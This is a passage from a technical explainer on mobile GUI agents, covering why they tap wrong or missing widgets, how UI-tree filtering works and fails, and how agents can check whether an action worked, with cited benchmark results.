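But the "unfamiliar" inputs in this test came from other datasets of mostly ordinary tasks, so GEM mainly had to recognise a change of dataset. When the researchers applied GEM to OS-Atlas, which had already trained on most of those phone datasets, GEM's accuracy on phones fell to 33%. GEM might well treat a request for a missing Shuffle button on an otherwise familiar screen as normal. The study shows that agents need a better way to recognise their limits, but not that unfamiliar apps cause them to invent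 widgets.

### Crowded screens

A long list of plausible widgets gives a model more ways to choose wrongly. *Lightweight Neural App Control* (2024) reports that an agent's failure rate rose slightly with the number of elements on the screen, which reached 150 in one set of recorded phone tasks and 290 in another. This association may not be causal, because the most crowded screens may belong to the most difficult apps.

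Xing and colleagues, however, found that GPT-4 tended to succeed more often in apps with longer screen descriptions (a correlation of 0.62), as did GPT-3.5 (0.37). They suggest that the agents struggled in apps that contained too little text. Extra text can help a model identify the right button as well as distract it, so description length is a poor measure of clutter.

*Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) reports an experiment that added elements to screenshots. Random additions misled GUI-Owl-7B in about 8.5% of cases when the fewest changes were allowed and 23.4% when the most were allowed, compared with about 5% and 14% for GUI-Owl-32B. Clutter can therefore cause errors even if nobody designs it to deceive. However, the increase may partly reflect repeated attempts on the same screen, so it doesn't measure the effect of each added element.

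In the MEGA-GUI experiments, models generally located a target more accurately in smaller crops of the screenshot, as long as the crop contained it. Some did much worse in the smallest crops, perhaps because they had trained mainly on full screens. Cropping removes competing widgets, but it also removes context and makes the target larger relative to the image, so having fewer candidates may not explain all of the benefit.

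The kind of clutter matters too. MIRAGE-Bench, the test of agent hallucinations described earlier, includes cases with pop-up advertisements, surveys and notifications in the text description of the screen. Eleven of the 13 models tested hallucinated in at most 2.1% of these cases. The highest rate was 15%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

None of these experiments varied the number of disabled or covered widgets in a list, which would most directly test why agents tap buttons that do nothing. The nearest evidence comes from *What's Missing in Screen-to-Action?* (2026), where giving models correct information about the key elements on a screen raised their accuracy and giving them false information lowered it. Because the researchers controlled the information, the results show that it caused the changes in accuracy. When a list presents the disabled Download button as an ordinary one, the model receives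 similarly false information, whether because the agent's software left out the button's state or because the UI tree was wrong, which the next section covers.

### Misreading what has already happened

An agent may also act as if its previous steps had gone differently. To test this, Zhang and colleagues built MIRAGE-Bench by stopping agents' runs just before a likely mistake. They then gave each model the same task, history and screen, and asked it for the next action.

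Three groups of cases are relevant. After an unexpected transition, the screen doesn't show the result that the agent's last action should have produced. In a repetitive history, the agent has already repeated an action and should try something else. An unachievable goal requires something that isn't there, such as a button or form field. OpenAI's o4-mini judged each answer to be faithful, incomplete or hallucinated, and agreed with human reviewers in 76% of a sample of 160 cases. If an agent kept searching for a missing field without reporting the problem, its answer counted as incomplete, not hallucinated.

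| Model | Unexpected transition | Repetitive history | Unachievable goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 35.1% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 46.2% | 33.0% | 41.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 37.2% | 31.2% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.4% | 59.1% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.4% | 43.8% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-chat* | 45.9% | 41.7% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner* | 36.5% | 21.3% | 34.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.0% | 22.7% | 63.1% |
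| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.5% | 32.5% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.2% | 34.8% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.9% | 33.3% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.7% | 43.5% | 57.1% |
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 34.5% | 59.3% |

*Results are incomplete because some cases were too long for these models.

Ten of the 13 models hallucinated most often when the goal was unachievable. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training for conversation encourages models to fill gaps with plausible guesses, but they didn't test this explanation. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet hallucinated about half as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet after an unexpected transition, but more often when the history was repetitive.

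None of these cases involved phones, and the models predate those of late 2026. The researchers also chose moments where agents were likely to fail. They didn't compare each case with a version in which the previous action had worked or the history contained no repetition, so the results show that models often err in these situations, but not how much the history contributes to the errors.

Xing and colleagues changed the history in GPT-4's prompts for Android's Camera app, where it repeated itself most. In each prompt, they told the agent how often it had been in the current state and had tried each action. This raised GPT-4's success rate by 27%. The result comes from one app and an old model, but it suggests that GPT-4 failed partly because its usual prompt didn't make the repetition clear enough.

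### How the causes combine in one tap

Suppose the user of the example music app asks the agent to download an album and play it on shuffle. The agent has already tapped the disabled Download button, D, and its history records only "tapped Download". The model wrongly treats the download as started and tries to locate a Shuffle button. The request implies that there is one, and many music apps put it beside Play. This app has no such button, but the agent's software requires coordinates and gives the model no way to report that the button is missing. The model outputs (960, 420), to the right of Play. That point is the centre of the heart icon, H, so the tap adds the album to the user's favourites.

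Telling the agent that Download was disabled might have stopped it one step earlier. A numbered list would have contained no Shuffle button, although the model could still have picked the heart's number by mistake. Asking the model separately whether the button existed might have led it to refuse. The error is harder to catch once the agent has tapped, because if the heart changes colour, a program that checks only whether the screen changed will count the tap as a success.

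## How does interface filtering work, and when does it remove the wrong widget?

Interface filtering removes widgets that appear unusable before the model chooses one. It can nearly eliminate taps on widgets that don't exist, such as the missing Shuffle button, because the model picks from a list instead of giving a position. But a filter relies on the phone's description of the screen, which can be wrong. In the example music app, a simple filter keeps the disabled Download button and removes the working heart icon. In a December 2025 study, a well-designed filter halved prompt length and slightly raised accuracy, but agents using a poorly designed one completed only half as many tasks as agents using AutoDroid's older method.

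### The procedure

A basic filter turns the UI tree into a short numbered list. Designs differ, but a typical one works like this:

1. Read the UI tree, including each widget's text, bounds, drawing order and attributes.
2. Copy the text of each non-clickable label to the clickable widget that contains it.
3. Remove widgets marked non-clickable.
4. Remove widgets whose bounds are entirely outside the screen.
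5. Remove widgets that something else covers.
6. Number the remaining n widgets from 0 to n − 1 and show the list to the model.
7. Accept the answer only if it contains a number from the list and an action that the widget supports. Otherwise, ask again.

The program must merge labels, or at least copy them, before it removes non-clickable widgets. Otherwise it deletes the label "Liked songs" and leaves a row with no name.

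A cautious program can also delete text only when it is a duplicate. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) describes a program for web pages that deletes a piece of text only if the name of the element directly above it in the tree already contains the same words. The program always keeps the text of headings, paragraphs and similar prose. On the example screen, this rule would keep the label B because the row C has no name of its own, but the model would still have to infer that B and C belong together.

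Removing every non-clickable widget can also hide information that the model needs to read, such as a price or an error message. AutoDroid avoids this by sorting widgets into five classes: buttons, checkboxes, scrollable areas, input fields and everything else. Plain text falls into the last class, so the model can read it but has no valid action to take on it. ADWISE, Guardian and RecAgent combine similar restrictions on the model's choices with feedback.

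### When does one widget cover another?

To find covered widgets, the program compares widgets whose bounds overlap. It uses the drawing order to determine which is on top, then checks whether the upper rectangle contains the lower one. Let l, t, r and b be the left, top, right and bottom edges of a widget. An upper widget v fully covers a lower widget w if:

l(v) ≤ l(w), t(v) ≤ t(w), r(v) ≥ r(w) and b(v) ≥ b(w).

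The banner F covers the "More apps" button E by this test, since 0 ≤ 60, 1860 ≤ 1900, 1080 ≥ 1020 and 2080 ≥ 2040. Several small widgets can together cover a larger one, so a thorough program subtracts every upper rectangle from w and checks whether any of w remains.

The test needs an exception for a widget's own contents. Android normally draws children over their parents, so the test would otherwise treat a row full of labels and icons as covered. A touch on a plain label still goes to the row, as it does with B and C. Only children that handle touches themselves, such as a bookmark button, reduce the area where the row can be tapped.

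A partly covered widget is harder to handle. If the banner began at 1950 instead of 1860, it would cover the lower 90 of E's 140 pixels, including E's centre at 1970. The agent would lose a working button if the program deleted E, but if the program kept E with its original bounds, a tap on the centre would open the advertisement.

Li, Baechler and colleagues (2022) describe a better solution in *Learning to Denoise Raw Mobile UI Layouts for Improving Datasets at Scale*. Their system, CLAY, cleans up recorded Android screens by deleting fully covered elements and trimming partly covered ones to their visible part. After trimming, E would extend from 1900 to 1950, and a tap on its new centre, at 1925, would work. But if a banner crossed the middle of a tall widget, two pieces would remain, and the program would have to choose one.

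Transparent layers cause a different problem, because a widget's bounds don't show whether users can see through it or whether it takes their touches. An app might stretch an invisible container across the screen to position a few buttons. If the container doesn't handle touches, they pass through to the widgets below, but the rectangle test would delete all of those widgets. By contrast, the dimmed layer behind a pop-up leaves the buttons beneath it visible but stops the user from tapping them.

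The program should therefore count a layer as a cover only if it takes touches. The clickable attribute helps identify such layers, even when they are disabled, because disabled clickable widgets still take touches. But a program relying on this attribute would miss a layer with custom touch code, like the heart icon's.

Agents make mistakes when this step fails. *A11y-Compressor* (2026), a study of desktop agents, reports that flattening the tree into a list hides the fact that an open dialog blocks the elements behind it, so agents try to use those elements. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes the same error on websites that stack several dialogs or overlays.

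### Filtering the example screen

The three removal rules delete B and H because they are marked non-clickable, G because it is off the screen, and E because the banner covers it. The table shows what remains and how further steps change the list.

| Steps used | Widgets listed | Remaining problems |
|---|---|---|
| Three removal rules | A, C, D, F | C has no name, D does nothing, and G and H are missing |
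| Label merging added | A, C ("Liked songs"), D, F | D does nothing, and G and H are missing |
| Enabled check added | A, C, F | G and H are missing |
| Scrolling added | A, C, F, G | H is missing |

Checking the enabled attribute removes a disabled Download button, but it also hides the fact that the app has a download function. If the user asks for a download, the model may search other menus for a button that was on the first screen. A better list would include "Download (disabled)" as text with no number, so the model could report the obstacle but couldn't tap the button. The check can also remove a widget that works, since Android has a setting that allows clicks on disabled widgets.

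Scrolling recovers the Settings row, G. AutoDroid scrolls automatically because, in Wen and colleagues' tests of an earlier agent design, GPT-4 got the scrolling steps right only 0.6% of the time and GPT-3.5 never did. Automatic scrolling also reduced AutoDroid's calls to the model by 13.7%. In an app with an endless feed, the program would need a limit on how far it scrolls.

None of these steps recovers the heart icon, H, because its clickable attribute is wrong. The program could keep every icon regardless of the attribute, but many icons are decorative, and the model might tap those instead. A filter that checks only whether widgets work will also keep the banner, F, because it works as its developer intended, even though tapping it is almost always a mistake.

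The best filter also depends on how the agent taps. An agent that requests clicks through Android's accessibility services may be able to press widgets that a finger can't. *Too Much Accessibility is Harmful!* (Mehralian, Salehnamadi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Airbnb. When only one traveller is left, the app disables the button that reduces the number of travellers, but a user could still press it through an accessibility tool and request a room for a negative number of people. The enabled check would remove this button even though such an agent could press it. Removing it is safer, because pressing it breaks the app's own rules.

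### What a numbered list can guarantee

If the program accepts only numbers from the list, the model, however poor it is, can't tap a widget that was absent from the UI tree. The only exception is a widget that disappears after the program reads the tree.

A widget on the list may not work. Without the enabled check, the model can choose D, and the program will accept the answer. A working widget may also be the wrong one. If the user wants Shuffle and the app doesn't have it, the model may choose Play instead.

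A model is more likely to choose the wrong widget if it has no way to report that its target is missing. In AutoDroid's answer format, −1 means that the task is complete. A model whose plan calls for a nonexistent Shuffle button must therefore choose the wrong widget or wrongly declare success. The filter prevents a tap on the nonexistent button but doesn't correct the plan. Developers could add a separate answer for "not listed", though most interface models in the VenusBench-GD test never correctly used a similar option.

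### AutoDroid never tested its filter separately

AutoDroid is an early example of this kind of filtering. It removes empty elements, merges plain labels inside the same interactive widget, and merges widgets that lead to the same screen, which it learns by exploring the app beforehand. These steps reduced the average number of choices on a screen from 36.4 to 13.2. The average prompt was 339 tokens, compared with 625 for an earlier design that listed every visible leaf element in the interface tree.

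With GPT-4, AutoDroid chose the same action as a human annotator in 90.9% of steps, compared with 54.5% for the earlier design. Wen and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the smaller number of choices. But AutoDroid also scrolled automatically and gave the model notes on where each button led. The ablations removed those notes and varied the training of a smaller model, but none restored the full list of widgets while keeping everything else the same, so the results don't show how much the filter contributed.

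Some of the improvement came from recognising when a task was complete rather than from choosing widgets. AutoDroid did this 93.7% of the time, while the earlier design never did. For taps alone, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 91.2%, but the notes could explain much of that gain.

### Testing pruned trees against fuller ones

*From User Interface to Agent Interface* (Ran, Gong and colleagues, 2025) tests filtering more directly. It found that interface descriptions make up 80% to 99% of the tokens in agents' prompts. One reason is that developers build a single visible component from many parts. A search box, for example, may take up 8 to 12 entries in the tree.

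UIFormer uses a language model to write a filtering program in advance. The program works up the tree of interface elements from the ends of its branches, and at each step it can remove an element, merge it with its children or leave them as they are. Each candidate program earns between 0 and 1 point for the share of tokens it saves, but loses 10 points if it drops important information or merges elements with different meanings, so token savings can't make up for either error. The finished program is ordinary code and takes an average of 5.7 milliseconds per screen.

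The researchers compared UIFormer with three older methods, including AutoDroid's, on 163 tasks in Android apps. GPT-4o was the model in each case.

| Method | What the model receives | Tokens per step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UIFormer | Related elements merged, with the tree's structure | 596 | 34.4% |
| AutoDroid's method | Interactive widgets, with equivalent ones merged | 1,206 | 30.7% |
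| Leaf elements | Every element at the end of a branch | 1,033 | 27.6% |
| Flat list | Elements grouped by type of interaction | 648 | 15.3% |

UIFormer and the flat list produced prompts of similar length, but the agent completed more than twice as many tasks with UIFormer. So what a filter keeps can matter much more than how much it removes. UIFormer's lead over AutoDroid's method is less certain because it is only six tasks (56 against 50).

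Merging a label with its input field can help a model choose the right field. In one task, an agent had to enter a restaurant bill of 56.6 in a tip calculator. In the list of leaf elements, the label "Bill Amount" was number 18 and its input field was number 25, with nothing to connect them. The model couldn't tell which field to use, and the task failed. When UIFormer combined the two into one field called "Bill Amount 0.00", the model chose it correctly.

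A second experiment used 500 recorded steps from AndroidControl to compare UIFormer with prompts that, according to Ran and colleagues, gave the models the tree directly.

| Model | Tokens, without UIFormer | Tokens, with UIFormer | Correct steps, without | Correct steps, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3,220 | 1,484 | 45.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 3,181 | 1,560 | 43.8% | 45.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3,452 | 1,603 | 40.4% | 42.4% |
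| DeepSeek-R1 | 3,454 | 1,605 | 40.2% | 45.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 3,181 | 1,560 | 42.4% | 44.4% |

All five models improved while using about half as many tokens, but they gained only 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points, or 9 to 24 steps out of 500. The models probably all saw the same sample of steps, in which case their results aren't five independent confirmations. The unfiltered trees may also have been fairly compact already, since they took about 2,800 tokens per screen with GPT-4o, compared with the 40,000 that Wen and colleagues reported for an average raw Android screen.

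The study also lists results with and without UIFormer for the 163 app tasks. But GPT-4o's "without" figures, 1,206 tokens and 30.7%, are identical to those for AutoDroid's method, so for that model at least, the study compares UIFormer with another filter rather than with the full tree.

Filtering helped more on websites than on phones because web pages contain much more clutter. In a test of 50 web tasks, UIFormer cut the average prompt from 52,146 tokens to 6,102 and raised the share of correct steps from 41.2% to 53.7%. Phone screens have less to remove, so a filter can more easily delete something useful.

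### Average accuracy can hide lost targets

Ran and colleagues don't report how often UIFormer removed the widget that the agent needed, and it could have removed some even though average accuracy rose. If a filter removes the correct widget in a share m of steps, and the model chooses correctly in a share b of the others, overall accuracy is (1 − m) × b. GPT-4o's 48% could mean that the filter never removed the correct widget and the model chose correctly in 48% of steps. It could also mean that the filter removed the correct widget in 5% of steps, making them impossible to get right, and the model chose correctly in 50.5% of the others.

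Such losses would matter more for a stronger model. If a model gets 97% of steps right with the full tree, a filter that loses 5% of targets will lower its accuracy to 95% at best. The five models in the AndroidControl test date from 2024 and early 2025 and got more than half of the steps wrong, so they had much more to gain from a simpler list than to lose from a missing widget. The benefits of filtering may not carry over to the best models of late 2026.

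Ran and colleagues found a conflict between short lists and complete ones. They asked seven language models to write a filter without UIFormer's restrictions. The three filters with the shortest output, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, all lost important information. The other four preserved it, but their output was at least 151% longer than UIFormer's. But the researchers used UIFormer's own output as the standard for completeness, so this comparison can't detect anything that UIFormer itself lost.

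### What if the app supplies no tree?

A filter can only remove widgets, so it can't help if the tree is empty or incomplete. Missing interface data caused about half of the failures in Zhang and colleagues' test of everyday apps, including some in Instagram, Spotify and YouTube. In other cases, the tree lacked only one essential part, such as the title box in Calendar or the time picker in Clock.

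The researchers had first tried a newer version of Android, but its accessibility service couldn't retrieve detailed trees from most system apps, so they returned to Android 11. A filter that works on one version may not work on the next, although this evidence comes from simulated phones and one piece of agent software.

Games and apps built from web pages may be especially difficult to filter. A game engine usually draws its own graphics, so Android may treat a screen of many buttons as one large picture. A11y Paradise's *An Epidemiology-inspired Large-scale Analysis of Android App Accessibility*, a summary of a large study, links the game engines Unity and Cocos2d-x to apps in which the screen reader TalkBack can reach few elements. It reports a similar link for tools that build apps for several platforms at once. For Cordova, which displays web pages inside an app, 75% of elements were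 in apps with this problem. Some of these tools are now old, and the link doesn't prove that they cause the problem.

More recent research suggests that such faults persist. *Bridging the Gap between Automated Intervention and Actual User Experience* (Huq, He and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 papers on automatically finding or fixing accessibility problems in mobile apps, and observed blind people using four Android apps in 20 sessions. The problems it catalogued include missing labels, elements that a screen reader can't reach and actions that have no effect. Each of these could mislead a filter, though the catalogue doesn't show how often they occur.

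### How reliable are the attributes?

Even a full tree can contain false entries. Li and colleagues built the CLAY dataset from Rico, a public collection of screens from more than 9,700 Android apps. Their software first removed elements such as those marked invisible, extremely small or fully covered. People then compared the remaining elements with the screenshots. Of 59,555 screens, 37.4% still had at least one invalid element, and about one element in nine was invalid.

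So simple rules missed many errors. But a tap on an "invalid" box wouldn't always fail. The category includes boxes around nothing and greyed-out controls in the background, but also boxes that don't line up well with a real widget, and a tap on the centre of a slightly shifted box might still work. The percentages may also not apply to current apps, because Rico was already in use by 2019.

*Modeling Mobile Interface Tappability Using Crowdsourcing and Deep Learning* (Swearngin and Li, 2019) also used screens from Rico. They asked people whether each of 20,174 elements looked tappable. People thought that 39% of the elements marked non-clickable looked tappable and that 10% of those marked clickable did not.

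The researchers treated the clickable attribute as correct and counted every disagreement as a human mistake, so these figures don't measure how often the attribute is wrong. Some of the 39% were probably plain labels that looked like buttons, but others may have been working widgets with a false attribute, like the heart icon. Telling the two apart would require tapping them.

In *Never-ending Learning of User Interfaces*, Wu, Krosnick and colleagues (2023) used a program that tapped elements in about 6,000 iPhone apps and compared screenshots from before and after each tap to detect whether anything had happened. In 93.4% of cases, its results matched the judgments of people who watched videos of the taps.

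The team then used the results to test a model trained on human judgements of screenshots. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of its "tappable" answers that were right with the share of tappable elements it found, and has a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.81 against other human judgements but only 0.60 against the results of real taps. Appearance is therefore an unreliable guide to what a tap will do, even for people. But the study didn't use Android's clickable attribute, so it can't show how often that attribute is false.

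### Hidden elements that remain in the tree

Some trees list elements that the user can't see or touch. Mehralian and colleagues found several kinds in 100 screens from 20 Android apps. The filter described above would catch the elements that were off the screen or underneath others. Other elements had zero area or impossible coordinates (such as a right edge to the left of the left edge), or belonged to a different app. A careful filter needs separate checks for these.

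However, a filter that removes everything belonging to another app would also remove widgets the agent needs. When Android asks whether an app may use the camera, the "Allow" button belongs to a separate system program, so the filter would hide it and the agent couldn't continue.

Failing to remove hidden elements can also create a security risk. AppLock, an app with more than five million installations, asks for a PIN before it shows a list of locked apps. Mehralian and colleagues found that the list was still in the tree beneath the PIN screen, so a TalkBack user could reach the hidden switches and unlock other apps without entering the PIN. An agent that uses accessibility services to click could do the same by accident if its filter didn't remove those switches. An agent that touches the screen would press the PIN pad instead.

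### Can screenshots fill the gaps?

A screenshot shows the heart icon even if the UI tree omits it, and it shows buttons in games and other apps whose UI trees are missing. Developers can combine the screenshot with a list of choices by drawing a number on each widget in the image, a method that Liu and colleagues describe in their survey. But if the numbers come from the UI tree, the heart icon may not get one. The agent then needs a separate program that finds tappable elements in the image.

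Such programs are useful but imperfect. A model that Wu and colleagues trained on the results of real taps had an F1 score of 0.86 for recognising tappable elements in iPhone screenshots. CLAY's image model found 82% of invalid elements, and 83.3% of the elements it flagged were invalid. In a set of 1,000 elements with CLAY's usual mix of valid and invalid ones, it would correctly remove about 91, leave about 20 invalid ones in place and delete about 18 valid ones. Those 18 are only about 2% of the valid elements, but the agent could need any of them.

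In Zhang and colleagues' test of everyday apps, adding screenshots helped each model complete only three or four more tasks out of 75. In one case, GPT-4o or o4-mini needed the screenshot to find the red button that ends a phone call. But the agent's software still couldn't act on widgets missing from the tree. An agent that taps coordinates could act on them, but those taps wouldn't have the protection of a validated list.

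The screenshots made each successful task about 25 times as expensive. For GPT-4o, the average cost rose from $0.09 to $2.46. At the prices the researchers used, $2.46 would buy almost a million input tokens, or about 170,000 for each step. That seems very high for a few images, so the increase may partly reflect how this software sent them. Screenshots also raise privacy concerns because they can reveal messages and photos unrelated to the task.

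An agent can process fewer images by using the tree by default and turning to images only when the tree fails. *LUMOS* (2026) takes this approach on desktop computers. The approach should work well when the tree is empty, because a program can easily detect that. It is less suited to a screen like the example, where the tree looks complete but one icon has a false attribute.

Filtering the image is another way to save tokens, but it carries the same risk as filtering the tree. *Where and How to Prune* (2026) tested methods that discard parts of a screenshot as the model processes it. Performance fell when the methods removed parts before the model's image encoder had processed them. Removing them later worked better, as long as the remaining parts were spread evenly across the screen and included some of the background, which can help a model judge where things are.

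## How can an agent tell whether its last action worked?

An agent's software can compare screenshots or UI trees from before and after an action, ask a model what happened, or predict the action's effect and then look for it. Comparing screenshots or trees takes little computation but shows only that something changed. A model can also recognise that the wrong thing changed, but it takes more computation and sometimes misreads the screen. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents*, traced 27% of a desktop agent's failed runs to wrong judgements by such a model. Even so, adding a check raised success rates by about 4 to 16 percentage points in the phone experiments below, although some of those experiments also changed other things.

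### Comparing pixels

The simplest check measures how much of the screenshot changed:

c = (number of pixels whose colour changed noticeably) / (number of pixels on the screen)

If c is above a threshold, the program treats the action as having had an effect. This check needs no model and works even in a game that has no UI tree.

Choosing the threshold is difficult. On the example screen, the advertising banner, F, takes up 9.2% of the pixels and the heart icon, H, only 0.6%. Any threshold low enough to detect a tap on the heart will also detect an animation in the banner. The program could take two screenshots before the tap and ignore whatever differs between them. This would filter out a constantly moving banner, but not a clock that changes once a minute or a notification that arrives just after the tap.

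A slow page causes the opposite error. If the program takes its second screenshot before the page loads, a successful tap looks like a failure. Waiting for the screen to stop changing would help, but a screen with an animated banner never stops changing. Some successful actions also produce no visible change, such as saving a setting in an app that shows no confirmation.

*MobileUse* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses pixel comparison only to find the changed regions of a phone screen. It draws boxes around these regions, and a model then judges whether the action worked.

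### Comparing UI trees

A program can ignore most animation by comparing the structure of the two screens. Kang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *PrecogUI*, reduce each screen to a list of interactive elements, recording only the type and bounds of each. Their program pairs up elements whose rectangles overlap closely and calculates the difference between the screens:

D = 1 − 2m / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of elements before and after the action, and m is the number of matched pairs. If the screen goes from 8 elements to 12 and 3 pairs match, D is 1 − 6/20, or 0.7. If every element keeps its place, D is 0.

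An animation inside the banner doesn't move the banner's bounds, so D stays at 0. But D also stays at 0 if the Download button's label changes to "Downloaded", because the list contains no text. Adding text to the comparison would fix this, but then changes to the clock and the advertisement's wording would count again. The method also needs a tree, which many apps don't supply.

Kang and colleagues measured how often layout change is a misleading sign of success. In 8.6% of their test transitions, the action succeeded but barely changed the layout, as when it confirmed a dialog. In another 5.2%, the action failed but changed the layout a lot, as when an accidental tap opened a different page. A rule based only on layout change misjudged 72.4% of these successes and 68.1% of these failures, which together made up almost 10% of all transitions. Some of these errors may have come from poor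 predictions, since the rule used layouts that a model had forecast before the action. With a filter for pop-ups and similar problems, and a check by a model after the action, the two error rates fell to 18.3% and 12.7%, or about 2% of all transitions.

### Asking a model to judge

Many agents show both screenshots to a multimodal model and ask whether the action did what the agent intended. Mobile-Agent-v2, a phone agent from 2024, already had a separate "reflection agent" for this job. Mi, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *D-Artemis*, publish the prompt for a more recent version. It gives the model the user's instruction, the current subgoal, the action, its expected result and the two screenshots, with red boxes around any changes. The model chooses one of four answers:

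- The action succeeded, or at least made progress.
- The action led to the wrong page, and the agent should return.
- The action changed nothing.
- The model can't tell. The prompt gives the example of a Save button that produces no visible response.

If the action failed, the model also describes the error and its likely cause.

Such a model can ignore a moving banner and understand that a filled heart means a saved album. But it can also miss a small change or misinterpret one it notices. Ma and colleagues examined 223 failed runs by GUI-Owl-32B on OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks, and attributed 61 of them to wrong verdicts on whether an action had worked. In 43 of the 61, the model misidentified what had changed on the screen. In the other 18, it identified the changes correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

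Their solution, Evidence-First Reflection, makes the model describe the changes before it judges them:

1. A program compares the pixels, puts numbered boxes around the changed regions and marks where the agent clicked.
2. The model describes the change in each box and labels it as relevant or as noise, such as a clock update. At this point it knows the coordinates of the click but not its purpose.
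3. The program removes the noise. The model then receives the cleaned screenshots, the descriptions and the purpose of the click, and decides whether the action succeeded.

An ablation with GUI-Owl-32B shows which parts of this procedure matter.

| Version of the check | Desktop tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary check in one step | 37.9% |
| One step, with boxes around the changes | 38.1% |
| Description first, without boxes | 42.1% |
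| Description first, with boxes, but the model knows the purpose from the start | 43.5% |
| Description first, with boxes, but no screenshots for the final verdict | 34.3% |
| Full method | 44.8% |

Adding boxes alone increased the number of successful tasks by only about one out of 361. Most of the improvement came from making the model describe the changes first. With the written descriptions but no screenshots, the agent did worse than with the ordinary check. Telling the model the purpose of the click too early reduced the number of successful tasks by about five, which suggests that a model is somewhat more likely to report a result if it already knows what the click was meant to do.

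These results come from desktop screens, which are larger and denser than phone screens, so an ordinary check may miss less on a phone. Averaged over four models, the full method took 13% to 16% more time per task and used 15% to 18% more tokens than an ordinary check.

An agent can save money by checking only doubtful actions. MobileUse calculates its confidence from the probabilities that the model assigned to the words naming the type of action, such as "click":

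confidence = (log p₁ + … + log pₖ) / k

The check runs only when this average is at or below a threshold. With a threshold of −0.01, which corresponds to a probability of about 99%, Li and colleagues skipped more than 85% of the checks, and the success rate fell by less than 1.5%. But in the main ablation, checking on demand raised MobileUse's success rate from 58.6% to 61.6%. They attribute this to avoiding wrong verdicts on actions that had worked.

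This measure can fail to flag non-functional actions because it covers the type of action but not its target. A model can assign high confidence to tapping and still select the disabled Download button, in which case the check won't run. MobileUse has a second check that reviews the last few steps when an action or a screenshot repeats. It might catch the mistake, but only after the agent has made it more than once.

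### Predicting the effect first

A check is more specific when the model knows what to look for. *Agent-SAMA* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent that maps the app as it goes, with screens as points and actions as the links between them. Before each action, a model predicts the next screen and writes down conditions that should hold before and after the step. For the Download button, the condition afterwards might be that a progress ring appears. Once the action has been taken, another call to the model compares the prediction with the real screen and returns "Success", "NoChange" or "Fail".

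Writing down the expected result also makes the check simple enough for a small model. In *EcoAgent* (Yi, Hu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o runs in the cloud and writes a plan with an expected result for every step. Qwen2-VL-2B, which the researchers chose as small enough to eventually run on a phone, compares each new screen with the expected result. It also turns each screenshot, which would take more than 1,400 tokens, into a summary of 50 to 150 tokens for the cloud model. This lowers the cost and sends less private information off the phone.

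EcoAgent averaged 1.5 to 1.9 calls to GPT-4o per task on AndroidWorld, while M3A, which does its planning and checking in the cloud, averaged 13.4. Their success rates were similar, at 25.6% to 27.6% for EcoAgent and 28.4% for M3A.

A prediction can be wrong even when the action works. EcoAgent's model writes its first plan for the whole task after seeing only the first screen, so it has to guess what later screens will look like. An overly specific prediction makes the checker reject an action that worked, while a vague one lets a failed action pass. For example, if the expected result of tapping Download is "the album page is open", EcoAgent's checker would accept the tap even if it did nothing, because the page was already open and the checker looks only at the later screen.

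### Four verdicts on one tap

Suppose the agent taps the disabled Download button, D, while the banner plays an animation. The four methods could plausibly give four different answers.

| Method | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing pixels | 9.2% of the screen changed, all of it in the banner | The action worked |
| Comparing UI trees | The same elements are in the same places | Nothing changed |
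| Asking a model | The button looks the same, but some apps download in the background | Uncertain |
| Predicting the effect | The expected progress ring did not appear | The action failed |

After the pixel comparison, the agent would continue as if the download had started. The prediction is right here, but it would be wrong in an app that lists its downloads on another page. An uncertain agent could open that page and check, though this would take a few extra steps.

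The tap failed because the button's enabled attribute was false. This information was in the UI tree before the tap, but none of the verdicts includes it.

The methods also differ on the earlier tap that hit the heart icon instead of a missing Shuffle button. A sensitive pixel comparison counts the tap as a success. A tree comparison counts it as having done nothing, because the layout stays the same. Only a check that takes the tap's purpose into account can detect that it did the wrong thing.

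### Three outcomes and what to do next

A useful check separates at least three outcomes, because each calls for a different response.

| Outcome | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Expected change | The list of liked songs opens | Continue |
| No change | The disabled Download button ignores the tap | Try something else |
| Unexpected screen | A tap meant for "More apps" opens an advertisement | Go back |

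An agent that confuses these outcomes can make matters worse. If it goes back after a tap that changed nothing, it leaves the album page for no reason. If it repeats a tap that worked without visible effect, it may undo the action or do it twice. A second tap on the heart would remove the album from the favourites, and a second tap on a Send button could send a duplicate message.

If an action doesn't change the screen, the agent should first wait in case the page is slow. PrecogUI's instructions suggest waiting 300 to 1,500 milliseconds when elements may load late. If the screen still hasn't changed, PrecogUI tries specifying the position another way, such as by a point inside the widget instead of the widget's number. This helps if the tap missed its target, but not if the button is disabled. In that case, the agent has to find a different route or tell the user that the app doesn't allow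 the action. The app may also have a bug. If the Download button were enabled but broken, the screen would look the same, and the agent could waste its remaining steps looking for its own mistake.

An agent that reaches an unexpected screen has to recover. *BacktrackAgent* (2025) describes an agent that was supposed to find a route to a nearby restaurant in Baidu's map app but opened a page of saved addresses. Its error detector marked the step as wrong, and a recovery module replaced the action with typing "nearby restaurants" into the destination field. Agent-SAMA uses its map of the app to find the last screen it had verified, then plans the steps back and checks each one. After two failures on the way back, it makes a new plan.

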